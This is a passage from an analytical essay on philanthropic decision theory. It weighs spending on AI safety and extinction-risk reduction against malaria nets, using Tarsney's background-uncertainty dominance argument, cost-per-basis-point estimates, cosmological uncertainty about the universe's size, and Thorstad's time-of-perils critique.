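| Rethink Priorities, default project | $133 million to $333 million | 4 × 10⁸ to 9 × 10⁸ |
| Grilo, median funding bar | $460 million | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| AI Impacts, one year's cost | $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion | 3 × 10⁹ to 10¹³ |
| Open Philanthropy, bar for pandemic research | $20 billion | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ |
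| Tarsney, one in a billion instead of 100 lives | $50 billion | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Tarsney, $1 million for a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ improvement | $5,000 trillion | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

Tarsney's one-in-a-billion grant is a pessimistic example. Saving the 100 people would cost $500,000 at $5,000 a life, and by most published figures the same money would lower the risk by much more than one in a billion. Grilo's median implies a reduction of about one in nine million. Tarsney's $1 million example is 100,000 times more pessimistic still, which is why it needs such wide background uncertainty.

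The table assumes that the grants cannot cause a disaster. If they can, the background usually has to be much wider. Sempere's remarks about the AI companies suggest that this is a real concern for AI safety work.

### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

People often answer the charge of gambling on tiny probabilities by pointing out that the risk from AI is not tiny. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, collect several estimates:

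| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, philosopher (2020) | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | 10% |
| Joseph Carlsmith, philosopher (2021) | Existential catastrophe from AI before 2070 | Over 10% |
| Machine learning researchers, median answer (2022) | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Toby Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic within a century | 3% |
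| Metaculus forecasters (2025) | An engineered pathogen cuts the population by a tenth or more by 2100 | 7.6% |

Ord reached his 10 per cent by multiplying a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20 per cent chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley are closer to Ord on the size of the risk, and closer to Carlsmith and the researchers on when such AI will arrive. The Metaculus figure combines two forecasts: a 33 per cent chance that the population falls that far within five years, and a 23 per cent chance that, if it does, an engineered pathogen is the cause.

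More recently, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) wrote in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that many experts put the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade at 0.3 per cent or more. His main illustration assumes a 1 per cent risk of death, a figure that does not come from a survey.

All of these numbers are rough. Shulman and Thornley point out that in an earlier survey, the researchers' answers changed implausibly with small changes in the questions' wording. The AI estimates in the table are also at least four years old. Taken together, the 2022 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059, and AI has since advanced fast enough that this date now looks late.

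The funder's p is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the fraction of that probability her grant removes, so even a perfect estimate of the danger would not be enough to calculate it. Suppose the risk from AI is 10 per cent and she gives $500,000 at Grilo's rate. Her grant removes about a millionth of the risk, which gives it a chance of about one in nine million (roughly 10⁻⁷) of averting the catastrophe. A person uneasy about long odds is uneasy about that chance, rather than the 10 per cent chance of the catastrophe itself.

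A larger risk leaves more for a grant to remove. If a funder removes a fixed fraction of the danger, p is ten times higher at a risk of 10 per cent than at 1 per cent. But people who think catastrophe is almost certain often doubt that anyone can make advanced AI safe, and if they're right, money may remove a smaller fraction. A funder who raises her estimate of the danger after reading an alarming survey should therefore ask what the survey implies about solutions before she raises p in proportion.

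### Assessing a grant alone or as part of a joint effort

One funder's p is tiny partly because thousands of other people are working on the same problem. Together they might lower the risk by a percentage point, which seems a much better gamble. Whether she can judge her grant by that combined effect depends on whether the others will change what they do in response to her.

If other funders will carry on regardless, a donor should count only the difference her own money makes, not the programme's total effect. GiveWell did this when it excluded half of the nets from its calculation.

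If funders' decisions depend on one another, looking at each grant alone can mislead all of them. Suppose a project would cut extinction risk by two basis points and needs $600 million from each of two foundations, both willing to pay up to $400 million per basis point. Each foundation reasons that the project will fail without its money, so it gives $600 million, believing that it is buying two basis points at $300 million per basis point. Together they spend $1.2 billion, or $600 million per basis point, which is more than either was willing to pay.

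The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If neither foundation has committed, each may reason that $600 million alone buys nothing, and a project worth doing at half the price would go unfunded. In both cases the foundations should talk and compare the total cost with the total effect. But once one has irrevocably paid, the other is right to consider only what its own share adds.

Economists sometimes use Shapley values to divide the credit for a joint result. A participant's Shapley value is the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could have joined. In the example, each foundation gets credit for one basis point. Sempere regards Shapley values as an ideal that nobody can calculate for extinction risk. As a rough substitute, he suggests reducing a grant's estimated effect in proportion to the number of people or steps it depends on.

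Pooling helps a grant pass the dominance test only when projects need a minimum amount of money or when one project makes another more effective. It does not help when returns are constant, because s/p stays the same.

### Counting only people alive now

Extinction-risk reduction may be worth funding even without counting the 10⁵² future lives that dominate expected-value calculations. About eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of extinction by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves 800,000 of them in expectation. At $5,000 a life, saving that many people with malaria nets would cost $4 billion. If cutting the risk by a basis point costs less than that, extinction-risk work saves more people now living per dollar than nets do, in expectation.

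Most of the published figures for AI safety are below that, some by a factor of hundreds. Open Philanthropy's conservative bar for pandemic research is above it. Counting years of life instead of lives would lower the $4 billion somewhat, because malaria mostly kills small children and the average person alive has fewer years left. The forum essay *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* similarly notes that an ageing population makes the work somewhat less valuable, but argues that its value depends much more on how far the next dollar reduces the risk.

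The most optimistic calculations have the same problem. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate by the forecaster Eli Lifland that extinction-risk work may save present people for $125 to $1,250 each. Those figures correspond to $100 million and $1 billion per basis point, the same range Linch had suggested funders should be willing to pay. If nobody can find projects at $100 million per basis point, funders can't save lives for $125 each.

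Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities made a more careful attempt in 2023. She counted people living in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren of today's young adults die, and gave no value to anyone later. She compared malaria nets with twelve imaginary projects costing $100 million each. The projects differ in how likely they are to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be good, and how much risk they remove if they succeed. The table shows five of them.

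| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 |
| Scenario 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.8 | 88 |
| Scenario 5 | 90% | 55% | 1.5 | 200 |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | – | – | – | 19 |

Because her inputs are so rough, Duffy calls one cause clearly better than another only if it does at least ten times as much good. Projects do ten times as much good as the nets if they remove about 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars. Grilo's median bar of 2.17 basis points per billion is above that level, while Scenario 1 does less good than the nets.

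Her nets cost about $52 per healthy year of life gained. If an extra healthy year from global health spending now costs closer to Coefficient Giving's $100, a project needs to cut extinction risk by only about 0.8 basis points per billion dollars to be ten times better than that spending.

Duffy's model also favours extinction-risk work through other assumptions. It assumes that every project has a positive expected effect, that a failure never adds as much risk on average as a success removes, and that even in the cautious scenarios $100 million has a one-in-five chance of changing the probability of human extinction. She lists all of these as limitations. A funder who thinks $100 million usually changes nothing should expect results below Scenario 1's.

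The comparison with animal charities is much less favourable. On Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer, campaigns against cages produce the equivalent of 1,132 healthy human years per $1,000, more than any of the projects in the table. With far lower weights for hens, they produce 73, still more than Scenario 1. A case that looks only a few generations ahead may be enough to move a funder from nets to AI safety, but it doesn't show that AI safety is the best use of her money.

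Scenarios 4 and 5 reduce risk by almost the same amount on average, but if Scenario 5 has any effect, there is a 45 per cent chance that it makes things worse. A funder with slight difference-making risk aversion would find Scenario 5 worse than doing nothing. Scenario 4 keeps a positive value, but it does about a tenth as much good as the nets in one of Duffy's two models of the aversion and about twice as much in the other. Shortening the time horizon therefore doesn't reliably persuade donors who want to be sure that their own money helped, even when a project is unlikely to backfire.

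Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending far more on reducing existential risk than they do now. They think the usual longtermist argument is useless in a democracy, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now for minuscule reductions in existential risk, and voters do not care that much about whether future generations exist.

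They begin with Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. At a constant rate, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, out of an expected population of nine billion, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is 5/9 × 1.85 per cent, or about 1 per cent. This is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

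Shulman and Thornley conclude that many available measures pass a cost-benefit test on these assumptions, and that a government following the test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one committed to longtermism. The pandemic measures they discuss include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families and safer laboratories.

The 1 per cent figure is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. Ord's 10 per cent for AI covers every existential catastrophe, including ones in which people lose control of their future but stay alive, and Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as mass death. In the other direction, they leave out engineered pandemics that kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. A package of measures can also pass the test on average while its most expensive parts fail, so governments and philanthropists should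 test each part separately.

Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. That would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year for two decades. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

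The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely. If spending 5 per cent of GDP removed only a tenth of the risk, the benefit would be a tenth of the cost. Jones therefore built a model in which the effectiveness of spending varies. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year (around $300 billion for the United States) was justified without placing any value on future generations.

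The effectiveness figures are open to question because nobody has tried spending on that scale. People who work on AI risk disagree about which projects reduce it and which make it worse, and a sudden large increase in public funding would pay for both kinds. Jones's result is good evidence that governments should look hard for ways to spend more, but much weaker evidence that they could usefully spend $300 billion next year.

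His standard is also far easier to meet than a philanthropist's. At $10 million a life, and counting only the roughly 340 million people in the United States, reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth about $340 billion. A donor who could buy malaria nets instead should pay no more than $4 billion for the same reduction, if she counts everyone now alive. A programme can therefore be an excellent use of American taxes and still save fewer people per dollar than nets.

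A funder who goes by expected value and believes she can buy a basis point for well under $4 billion can choose AI safety over malaria nets for the sake of people already born, without the argument from background uncertainty. If she is risk-averse about the total, she may still want that argument, but less depends on it. With eight billion lives at stake and an IQR of 1.4 × 10¹¹ LE, AI safety dominates as soon as a basis point costs less than about $3.8 billion, so her attitude to risk can affect the choice only if the cost is between $3.8 billion and $4 billion.

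With Tarsney's minimum IQR of 10⁹ LE, a basis point of risk reduction has to cost less than about $360 million to pass the dominance test. Adding 10⁵² future lives does not change that figure, because eight billion lives are already vast compared with so narrow a background. Future generations can affect the test only if the background is much wider than Tarsney's minimum, and they become essential to the case once a basis point costs more than $4 billion.

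## How wide and how independent the background is

The dominance test takes the funder's background uncertainty as given. It gives the right answer only if that uncertainty is wide, with large tails, and independent of what her grant achieves. The case for width is fairly strong. Independence is much harder to defend, and some of the best evidence for width is unusable when width and independence are considered together.

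### Lives on Earth so far

Tarsney starts with the people and animals who have already lived. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. At least 10¹¹ mammals and 10¹³ vertebrates are alive now, which suggests that more than 10¹⁸ mammals and 10²¹ vertebrates have ever lived. Even the present populations are uncertain by several powers of ten, and insects may count as well. Nobody knows whether the average life was good or bad for the creature living it.

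He bases his minimum IQR of 10⁹ LE on this evidence and on our ignorance about the rest of the universe. He doesn't derive the figure from a model, but we can check how much uncertainty it requires. If the number of lives is known, the IQR of their total welfare is that number multiplied by the IQR of average welfare per life. The table shows how uncertain the average must be for the total's IQR to reach his minimum, and to reach the 1.4 × 10¹¹ LE at which the one-in-a-billion grant dominates saving 100 lives.

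| Whose lives count | Number of lives | IQR of the average needed for 10⁹ LE | IQR of the average needed for 1.4 × 10¹¹ LE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 × 10⁹ | 0.13 LE | 18 LE |
| All humans so far | 10¹¹ | 0.01 LE | 1.4 LE |
| All mammals so far | 10¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ LE | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ LE |
| All vertebrates so far | 10²¹ | 10⁻¹² LE | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ LE |

Anyone who counts all past humans should accept the minimum, since her uncertainty about the value of the average human life only has to be a hundredth of the value of a happy life. She reaches the larger figure from human history alone only if that uncertainty exceeds the full value of a happy life. If vertebrates count even slightly, she easily exceeds the larger figure. Her judgement of the one-in-a-billion grant therefore depends on whether she counts animals or beings elsewhere in the universe.

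Tarsney argues that background uncertainty also constrains people with narrower concerns. Someone who cares only about her village is still far more uncertain about how the village will fare than about the stakes of most of her choices. Someone who also cares about keeping promises will rarely give one promise a weight close to 10⁹ LE. Both points hold for everyday decisions, but not for every long shot. A funder who cares only about people now alive cannot plausibly have an IQR above 10¹¹ LE.

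He also counts the results of other people's future choices. If those results are independent of one another, their combined spread grows only with the square root of their number, so they add very little here. If the result of each choice had a standard deviation of 100 lives, it would take about 10¹⁸ choices to produce an IQR of 1.4 × 10¹¹ LE.

### The size of the universe

The total beyond Earth depends on how large the universe is, how often life arises and how well that life fares. Tarsney cites a 2011 analysis by Mihran Vardanyan and colleagues, who estimated that the whole universe has at least about eight times the volume of the part we can observe. Some theories of the early universe imply that if the whole universe were shrunk to the size of the Earth, the observable part would be smaller than a grain of sand. Tarsney knows of no cosmologist who has proposed an upper limit on the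 universe's size.

Whether the universe is finite depends partly on the curvature of space, which cosmologists describe with the parameter Ω_K. On the simplest assumption about its overall shape, the universe is finite if Ω_K is negative, which means space is closed, and infinite if Ω_K is zero or positive. Data from the Planck satellite, taken alone, suggested in 2018 that space was closed. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) explains that more recent data mildly favour an open universe, in which Ω_K is positive.

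Much of the new evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps distant galaxies to trace how the universe has expanded. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines DESI's measurements with the cosmic microwave background, the light left over from the early universe, and finds Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011, about two standard errors from flat. *It's All Ok* (2025) found a similar hint in an earlier DESI analysis, corresponding to a radius of curvature of roughly 300 billion light years.

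The lean is too weak to be conclusive. In *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), it is 2.4 standard errors with one treatment of the microwave background and below two with another. It disappears if the model allows dark energy to change over time. But the measurements still raise the lower limit on the universe's size. Even if the true curvature were three standard errors below the 2026 DESI estimate, the universe would be closed but have more than 3,000 times the volume of the observable part.

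We know little about how much of that space contains anyone. Tarsney cites a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg and colleagues, who found a substantial chance that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe. Even if there is none, there may be some farther away, since a larger universe gives life more chances to arise. But life could be so rare that even a region thousands of times the size of the observable universe would contain only us. We know even less about how many beings an inhabited planet supports, especially if it gives rise to an advanced civilisation.

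### A small chance of a narrow background

Although these facts point towards astronomically wide uncertainty, a funder should also give some probability to a much smaller moral universe, in which humans are alone and other animals don't count. That possibility affects the test far more than its probability suggests.

Suppose the background has a Laplace distribution with a small scale r₁ with probability w, and otherwise one with a large scale r₂. Both have the same centre, and the prize is vast compared with either. The hardest level for the long shot to win is at the centre. Half the probability lies below it, so the long shot raises the chance of reaching it by p/2. The safe grant raises that chance by s times the density there, which is w/(2r₁) + (1 − w)/(2r₂). The threshold is therefore

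p* ≈ s × [w/r₁ + (1 − w)/r₂].

When r₂ is enormous, its term vanishes, and the background works like a single Laplace distribution with a scale of r₁/w.

A funder might give a 20 per cent chance to the small moral universe, with an IQR of 10¹⁰ LE, and an 80 per cent chance to a large one, with an IQR of 10²⁰ LE. The IQR of her combined distribution is about 7 × 10¹⁹ LE, but it counts as only 5 × 10¹⁰ LE in the dominance test, so the one-in-a-billion grant fails. The grant would pass only if she lowered the probability of the small moral universe to about 7 per cent. A grant at Grilo's median funding bar, which needs 1.3 × 10⁹ LE, passes in either case.

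The s/IQR rule fails here because a modest chance of a narrow background puts a tall spike in the density. A funder should therefore focus more on how confident she is that the background is not narrow than on how wide it might be.

### Three arguments for large tails

Besides width, dominance at every level needs large tails, and Tarsney gives three reasons to expect them.

First, the condition is easy to satisfy. It fails only if the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring totals grows without limit as the totals become more extreme. A funder would then eventually have to consider one total vastly more likely than another that was just one LE worse, with no evidence to distinguish them. He illustrates this with two neighbouring totals around minus 19 trillion LE.

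The principle is sound, but the illustration exaggerates. With a normal distribution and an IQR of 10⁹ LE, the less extreme of those totals is only about 0.003 per cent more likely than its neighbour. The difference becomes large only around 5 × 10¹⁷ LE below the average, which is more than 700 million standard deviations, so someone could use a normal distribution without holding a strange opinion about any total she takes seriously.

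His second argument builds a model from a proposal by Vardanyan and colleagues that, if the universe is finite, we should start by treating every amount of curvature up to some maximum as equally likely. The radius of a closed universe varies with one over the square root of its curvature, and its volume with the cube of the radius, so the probability of a volume greater than V falls in proportion to V^(−2/3). Multiplying V by 1,000 makes that probability only 100 times smaller, a far slower decline than an exponential one. Observations can't make the probability fall faster at large volumes, because measurements cannot distinguish very slight curvature from none.

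To get from volume to value, Tarsney needs two more assumptions. The number of beings per galaxy must not fall sharply in larger universes, and average welfare must have some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative. The second assumption is essential because if a funder were certain that average welfare was positive, a larger universe could only be better. Size would then produce a long tail of very good totals but no tail of very bad ones, and she needs the bad tail when she compares a certain benefit with a long shot. If the safe grant is itself a gamble, Mu and colleagues show that the option with the higher expected value may fail to dominate even with a heavy bad tail.

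The remaining argument, which is the most useful, is that a funder who is unsure which distribution is right should average them. Far enough out, the heaviest-tailed distribution determines the tails of the average, so giving any positive probability to a large-tailed distribution gives her large tails. Suppose she is almost sure that the background is normal, but gives a one-in-a-million chance to a Laplace distribution whose scale is ten times the normal one's standard deviation. The one-in-a-billion grant then dominates once the background's IQR reaches about 6 × 10¹¹ LE, compared with 1.4 × 10¹¹ LE for a pure Laplace background. Her doubt about the tails therefore raises the required width by a factor of about four, which is small beside the other uncertainties.

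### If the universe is infinite

All these calculations assume a finite total. The recent lean towards an open universe makes that assumption a little less safe, because an infinite universe may contain infinite amounts of both good and bad. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that if the future contains infinite value, many of the theories that support longtermism seem to imply that no available action is better than any other.

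Tarsney had already given a partial answer in an early draft of his paper on dominance. Suppose there is a 45 per cent chance that the world is infinitely good whatever we do, a 45 per cent chance that it is infinitely bad whatever we do, and a 10 per cent chance that it is finite. If it is finite, one option yields 10 and another yields 11. Neither option has a defined expected value, but the second dominates. More generally, if two options give the same probabilities of infinite outcomes, dominance depends only on how they compare when the total is finite.

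On this approach, a funder who is 97 per cent sure that the universe is infinite can still use the earlier thresholds, because both grants' finite-world effects are multiplied by the same 3 per cent, which cancels when she compares them. She would be choosing as if the universe were finite, which she thinks is probably false, but that is reasonable if nothing she does matters in an infinite universe.

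The answer fails if her grant changes the chance of an infinitely bad outcome. If saving humanity would make an endless future of suffering even slightly more likely, the safe grant gives a better chance of reaching every sufficiently low finite total. The long shot then cannot dominate, however wide the background is. This holds even if survival is much more likely to lead to an endless happy future than to an endless future of suffering.

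A better theory of value might also allow finite acts to matter in an infinite world. According to the forum essay *eternal futures and finite agency a metaphysical challenge*, Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in their 2025 version that people can still act meaningfully by influencing finite parts of such a world. That would give a funder reason to save 100 lives or to prevent extinction, but it would not be enough to restore the argument from background uncertainty.

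Dominance also requires comparisons between worlds with different backgrounds, because it lets a benefit in one possible universe make up for a benefit lost in another. A theory might imply that adding 100 happy lives improves an infinite world, but that two worlds with infinitely many differences can't be compared. The funder would then have to consider each background separately, and within each one the safe grant would again guarantee an improvement of 100 lives.

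Tarsney assumes that the true theory will compare infinite worlds in some useful way, and he points out that expected value has at least as much trouble with them. He is right that a ranking would be enough, even without numbers measuring how much better one world is than another. But there is no agreed ranking, and the argument needs one that covers worlds with different backgrounds. Until there is one, the argument is well supported only for the finite case.

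### Unknowns that affect both sides

Tarsney makes independence part of the definition of background uncertainty, so examples of correlation can't refute his theorems. But there are good reasons to think that a large part of a real funder's uncertainty about the universe doesn't meet that definition.

Much of what makes the total uncertain also makes the value of human survival uncertain. We don't know which beings are conscious. If digital minds can be conscious, distant civilisations and our own future may both contain far more welfare than we would otherwise think. We also don't know how much different beings' welfare counts, for instance whether it counts for more in beings with more neurons. Above all, we don't know whether advanced civilisations tend to be good for the beings in them. If we learned that life was horrible for most aliens, we should worry more about our descendants.

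A funder's choice may also be evidence about the background. If agents in distant galaxies reason much as she does, her decision to fund a long shot is evidence that they will fund theirs. On theories of rational choice that count this kind of evidence, the other agents' decisions depend on hers, so she can't include the results in the background.

An unknown that affects the size of both the background and the value of survival weakens the case for the long shot only to a limited extent. Suppose both are much larger if digital minds count morally than if they don't. If survival is good either way, the long shot still dominates as long as the remaining uncertainty is wide enough under each hypothesis. An unknown that determines whether survival is good or bad weakens the case much more.

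### A good universe or a bad one

Suppose a project is certain to save a civilisation, and the only doubt is whether saving it is good. Civilisations tend to be either good or bad, with equal probability. If they tend to be good, the project adds 3 units of value and the background is +100. If they tend to be bad, the project subtracts 1 unit and the background is −100.

| Total value | Civilisations tend to be good | Civilisations tend to be bad |
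|---|---|---|
| Without the project | 100 | −100 |
| With the project | 103 | −101 |

The project has a positive expected value:

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = +1.

A risk-averse giver cares more about a unit of value when the world is bad. If a unit matters four times as much to her then, the project's risk-averse value is

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 × 1 = −0.5,

so she should refuse it. Her attitude needn't be extreme. The utility function −e^(−x/144) gives almost exactly this ratio between a world at −100 and one at +100.

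She is very uncertain about the background, which could be 200 units higher or lower, but this uncertainty leads her to refuse the project rather than moving her towards expected value. The project adds value when the background is high and she needs it least, and does harm when the background is low and a loss matters most to her.

Only uncertainty that would remain if we knew which hypothesis was true can make the project dominate. We can model it as a Laplace distribution around both +100 and −100, independent of everything else. The project then dominates doing nothing if the scale of that distribution is at least about 184 units. If the project's result had been independent of the background, a scale of 1.64 units would have been enough. The correlation makes the required scale more than a hundred times larger because the remaining uncertainty has to spread across the 200-unit gap between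 a good universe and a bad one, as well as the few units at stake in the project.

The opposite correlation would help. Suppose the project adds 3 units when the background is bad and subtracts 1 when it is good. Its expected value is still +1, but the same giver now values it at

0.5 × 4 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = +5.5.

The project now acts as insurance. The total is either 99 or −97 instead of 100 or −100, so the project raises the average and narrows the spread. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and is risk-averse about the total should accept it, even without further background uncertainty.

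Human survival might have this pattern if most of the universe's suffering were in places without advanced life, such as planets full of wild animals. A surviving humanity could relieve some of that suffering, and would have more to relieve in a worse universe. But this assumes that our descendants would want to help and would not spread such ecosystems themselves. It seems more likely that our future would be better where the rest of the universe is better, and worse where it is worse, since whatever makes civilisations cruel or kind elsewhere probably affects ours too.

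### Running the comparison under each hypothesis

A natural fix is to list the shared unknowns and compare the grants under every combination of answers. If the long shot dominates under every combination, it dominates overall, because the overall chance of reaching any level is the probability-weighted average of the chances under each combination.

The table applies this to the one-in-a-billion grant and the 100 lives. The figures are illustrative, and the remaining uncertainty has a Laplace distribution under each hypothesis.

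| Hypothesis | Value of success (LE) | Scale of remaining uncertainty (LE) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans count, and we are alone | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁰ | Neither grant dominates |
| Earth's other animals count too | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ | The long shot dominates |
| There are many civilisations, mostly good | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁰ | The long shot dominates |
| There are many civilisations, mostly bad, and ours would be too | −10¹⁶ | 10²⁰ | The 100 lives dominate |

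If the funder gives no weight to the last hypothesis, the repair works tolerably well, because the long shot wins or is permissible in every remaining row. It can dominate overall without dominating in the first row if that row has a probability below about 10 per cent, by the same calculation as for a small chance of a narrow background. Comparing the rows separately is therefore a stricter test than dominance requires.

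Widening the background does not help in the last row, because a harmful long shot does not dominate at any width. The funder has to weigh the hypotheses against each other instead.

Dominance can still help her if enough uncertainty remains. Suppose survival is worth either +a or −a, the remaining uncertainty has the same scale under both hypotheses, and g is the gap between the average backgrounds in a good universe and a bad one. The formula for grants that could backfire then gains one term, and the long shot dominates if the scale is at least about

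(a + g) ÷ ln(odds that survival is good).

With odds of nine to one, a = 10¹⁶ LE and g = 10²⁰ LE, the scale has to be about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ LE. If the background were independent of whether survival is good, g would be zero and a scale of 4.6 × 10¹⁵ LE would be enough.

Even if a funder knew that most civilisations were good, their number could still vary by many powers of ten, but this is not the kind of uncertainty she needs. If civilisations are good on average, having more of them makes the total better, so not knowing their number leaves hardly any chance of a very bad total. Tarsney's model of the universe's size had a heavy bad tail only because average welfare might be negative. Assuming that average welfare is positive removes that tail in exactly the case where the long shot is worth funding.

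The history of animals on Earth is a better source of independent uncertainty. Most of it happened before anyone could affect it, and whether the average fish had a life worth living is fairly weak evidence about whether a human future would be good. There is some connection, because our descendants might farm fish or take wild animals to other planets. Suppose that, with the shared unknowns held fixed, a funder's estimate of the average vertebrate's welfare has an IQR of a billionth of an LE. With 10²¹ vertebrates, the IQR for their total welfare is 10¹² LE, several times what the one-in-a-billion grant needs.

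The funder needs to estimate this leftover spread. If she is confident that human survival would be good and that vertebrates have at least a little moral weight, she can reach 10¹¹ LE without relying on distant galaxies. If she is unsure about vertebrates, her usable IQR may be closer to Tarsney's minimum, which is still enough for AI safety work on the lower published cost estimates. If she has serious doubts about whether survival would be good, she needs to settle those first, because the required spread then depends on the gap between a good universe and a bad one.

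## Whether expected value favours extinction-risk work

Background uncertainty pushes a risk-averse funder towards whichever grant has the higher expected value. Most of the long shots considered so far would add 10¹⁶ lives or more if they succeeded. If survival would add far fewer lives than that, wide background uncertainty can require the funder to save the 100 people instead. A funder therefore needs to estimate how much survival would add, and critics give several reasons to expect less than Bostrom's figures suggest.

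### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the likelier extinction is, the less there is to gain from preventing it once. The simplest model, which comes from Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

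The future is worth four times as much as a century of human life if the extinction risk is 20 per cent per century, and nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and later risks stay the same, the gain is f × v, where v is the value of one century. Even removing all of this century's risk would therefore add only one century's worth of value. The gain doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the same percentage cut removes more of it but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel.

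This model values an absolute reduction p in extinction risk at p × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. If v is ten billion LE and r is 20 per cent, v/r is 5 × 10¹⁰ LE. The one-in-a-billion grant then saves only 50 lives in expectation, so the funder should save the 100 people instead. The two grants have equal expected value at a risk of 10 per cent, and at 1 per cent the one-in-a-billion grant is ten times as good. With the 20 per cent risk and a Laplace background whose IQR is 1.4 × 10¹¹ LE, saving the 100 people dominates, although the one-in-a-billion grant dominates at the same IQR if its potential payoff is vast.

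Even if the argument is right, cheaper grants for reducing extinction risk still do more good than malaria nets. At Grilo's median cost of $460 million per basis point of risk reduction, they save a life for about $92 when the risk is 20 per cent per century, compared with $5,000 for nets. Nets would do more good only if a basis point cost more than $25 billion.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the same reasoning to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion biosecurity programme that removes 1 per cent of the risk of biological extinction, and assumed that, without extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth at any time for a million years. Thorstad also assumes that extinction risk from all causes is 20 per cent per century and that the programme reduces risk only in the present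 century.

| Risk of biological extinction per century | Original cost per year of life | With a 20% total risk | With a 20% total risk and an effect this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.005% | $50 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for global health is about $100 per year of life, so the programme is less cost-effective than global health in every row of the last column. But even in the first row, the programme reduces risk by only two basis points, at $125 billion each, which is about 270 times Grilo's median. That high price contributes at least as much to the programme's poor result as the other risks humanity faces do.

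Assuming that each century is worth more than the last raises the value of survival, but it also makes the value of reducing extinction risk fall more steeply as the estimated risk rises. If the Nth century from now is worth N² times the present one, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries, while cutting a 0.2 per cent risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000. With N³, which might describe steady expansion through space, the value for the 20 per cent risk rises to about 60.

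### The time of perils

The usual reply is the time of perils hypothesis, a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that new technology makes the next few centuries unusually dangerous, but that humanity will be much safer if it gets through them. The next table gives the value, in present centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a 20 per cent risk per century until the danger passes.

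| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The period of high risk also has to be short. At a 20% risk per century, humanity would have only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty centuries, so making the first century safer hardly matters. Risk after that period must also be extremely low to support the largest estimates. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity lasts a billion years. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long requires an average risk below about two in a million per century.

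Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall and finds none of them convincing:

- Humanity might grow wiser and more united. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most twenty times as much reason to care about extinction as they do.
- Richer societies might spend more on safety. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which extra consumption matters less as people get richer and staying alive matters more, so society moves workers into safety and the risk falls towards zero. In his model consumption drives the risk, whereas the main worries are about technology. His result also requires society to divide its resources optimally.
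- People might settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand per century, against one in six for the total. A hostile AI or an engineered pathogen could probably follow people to Mars.

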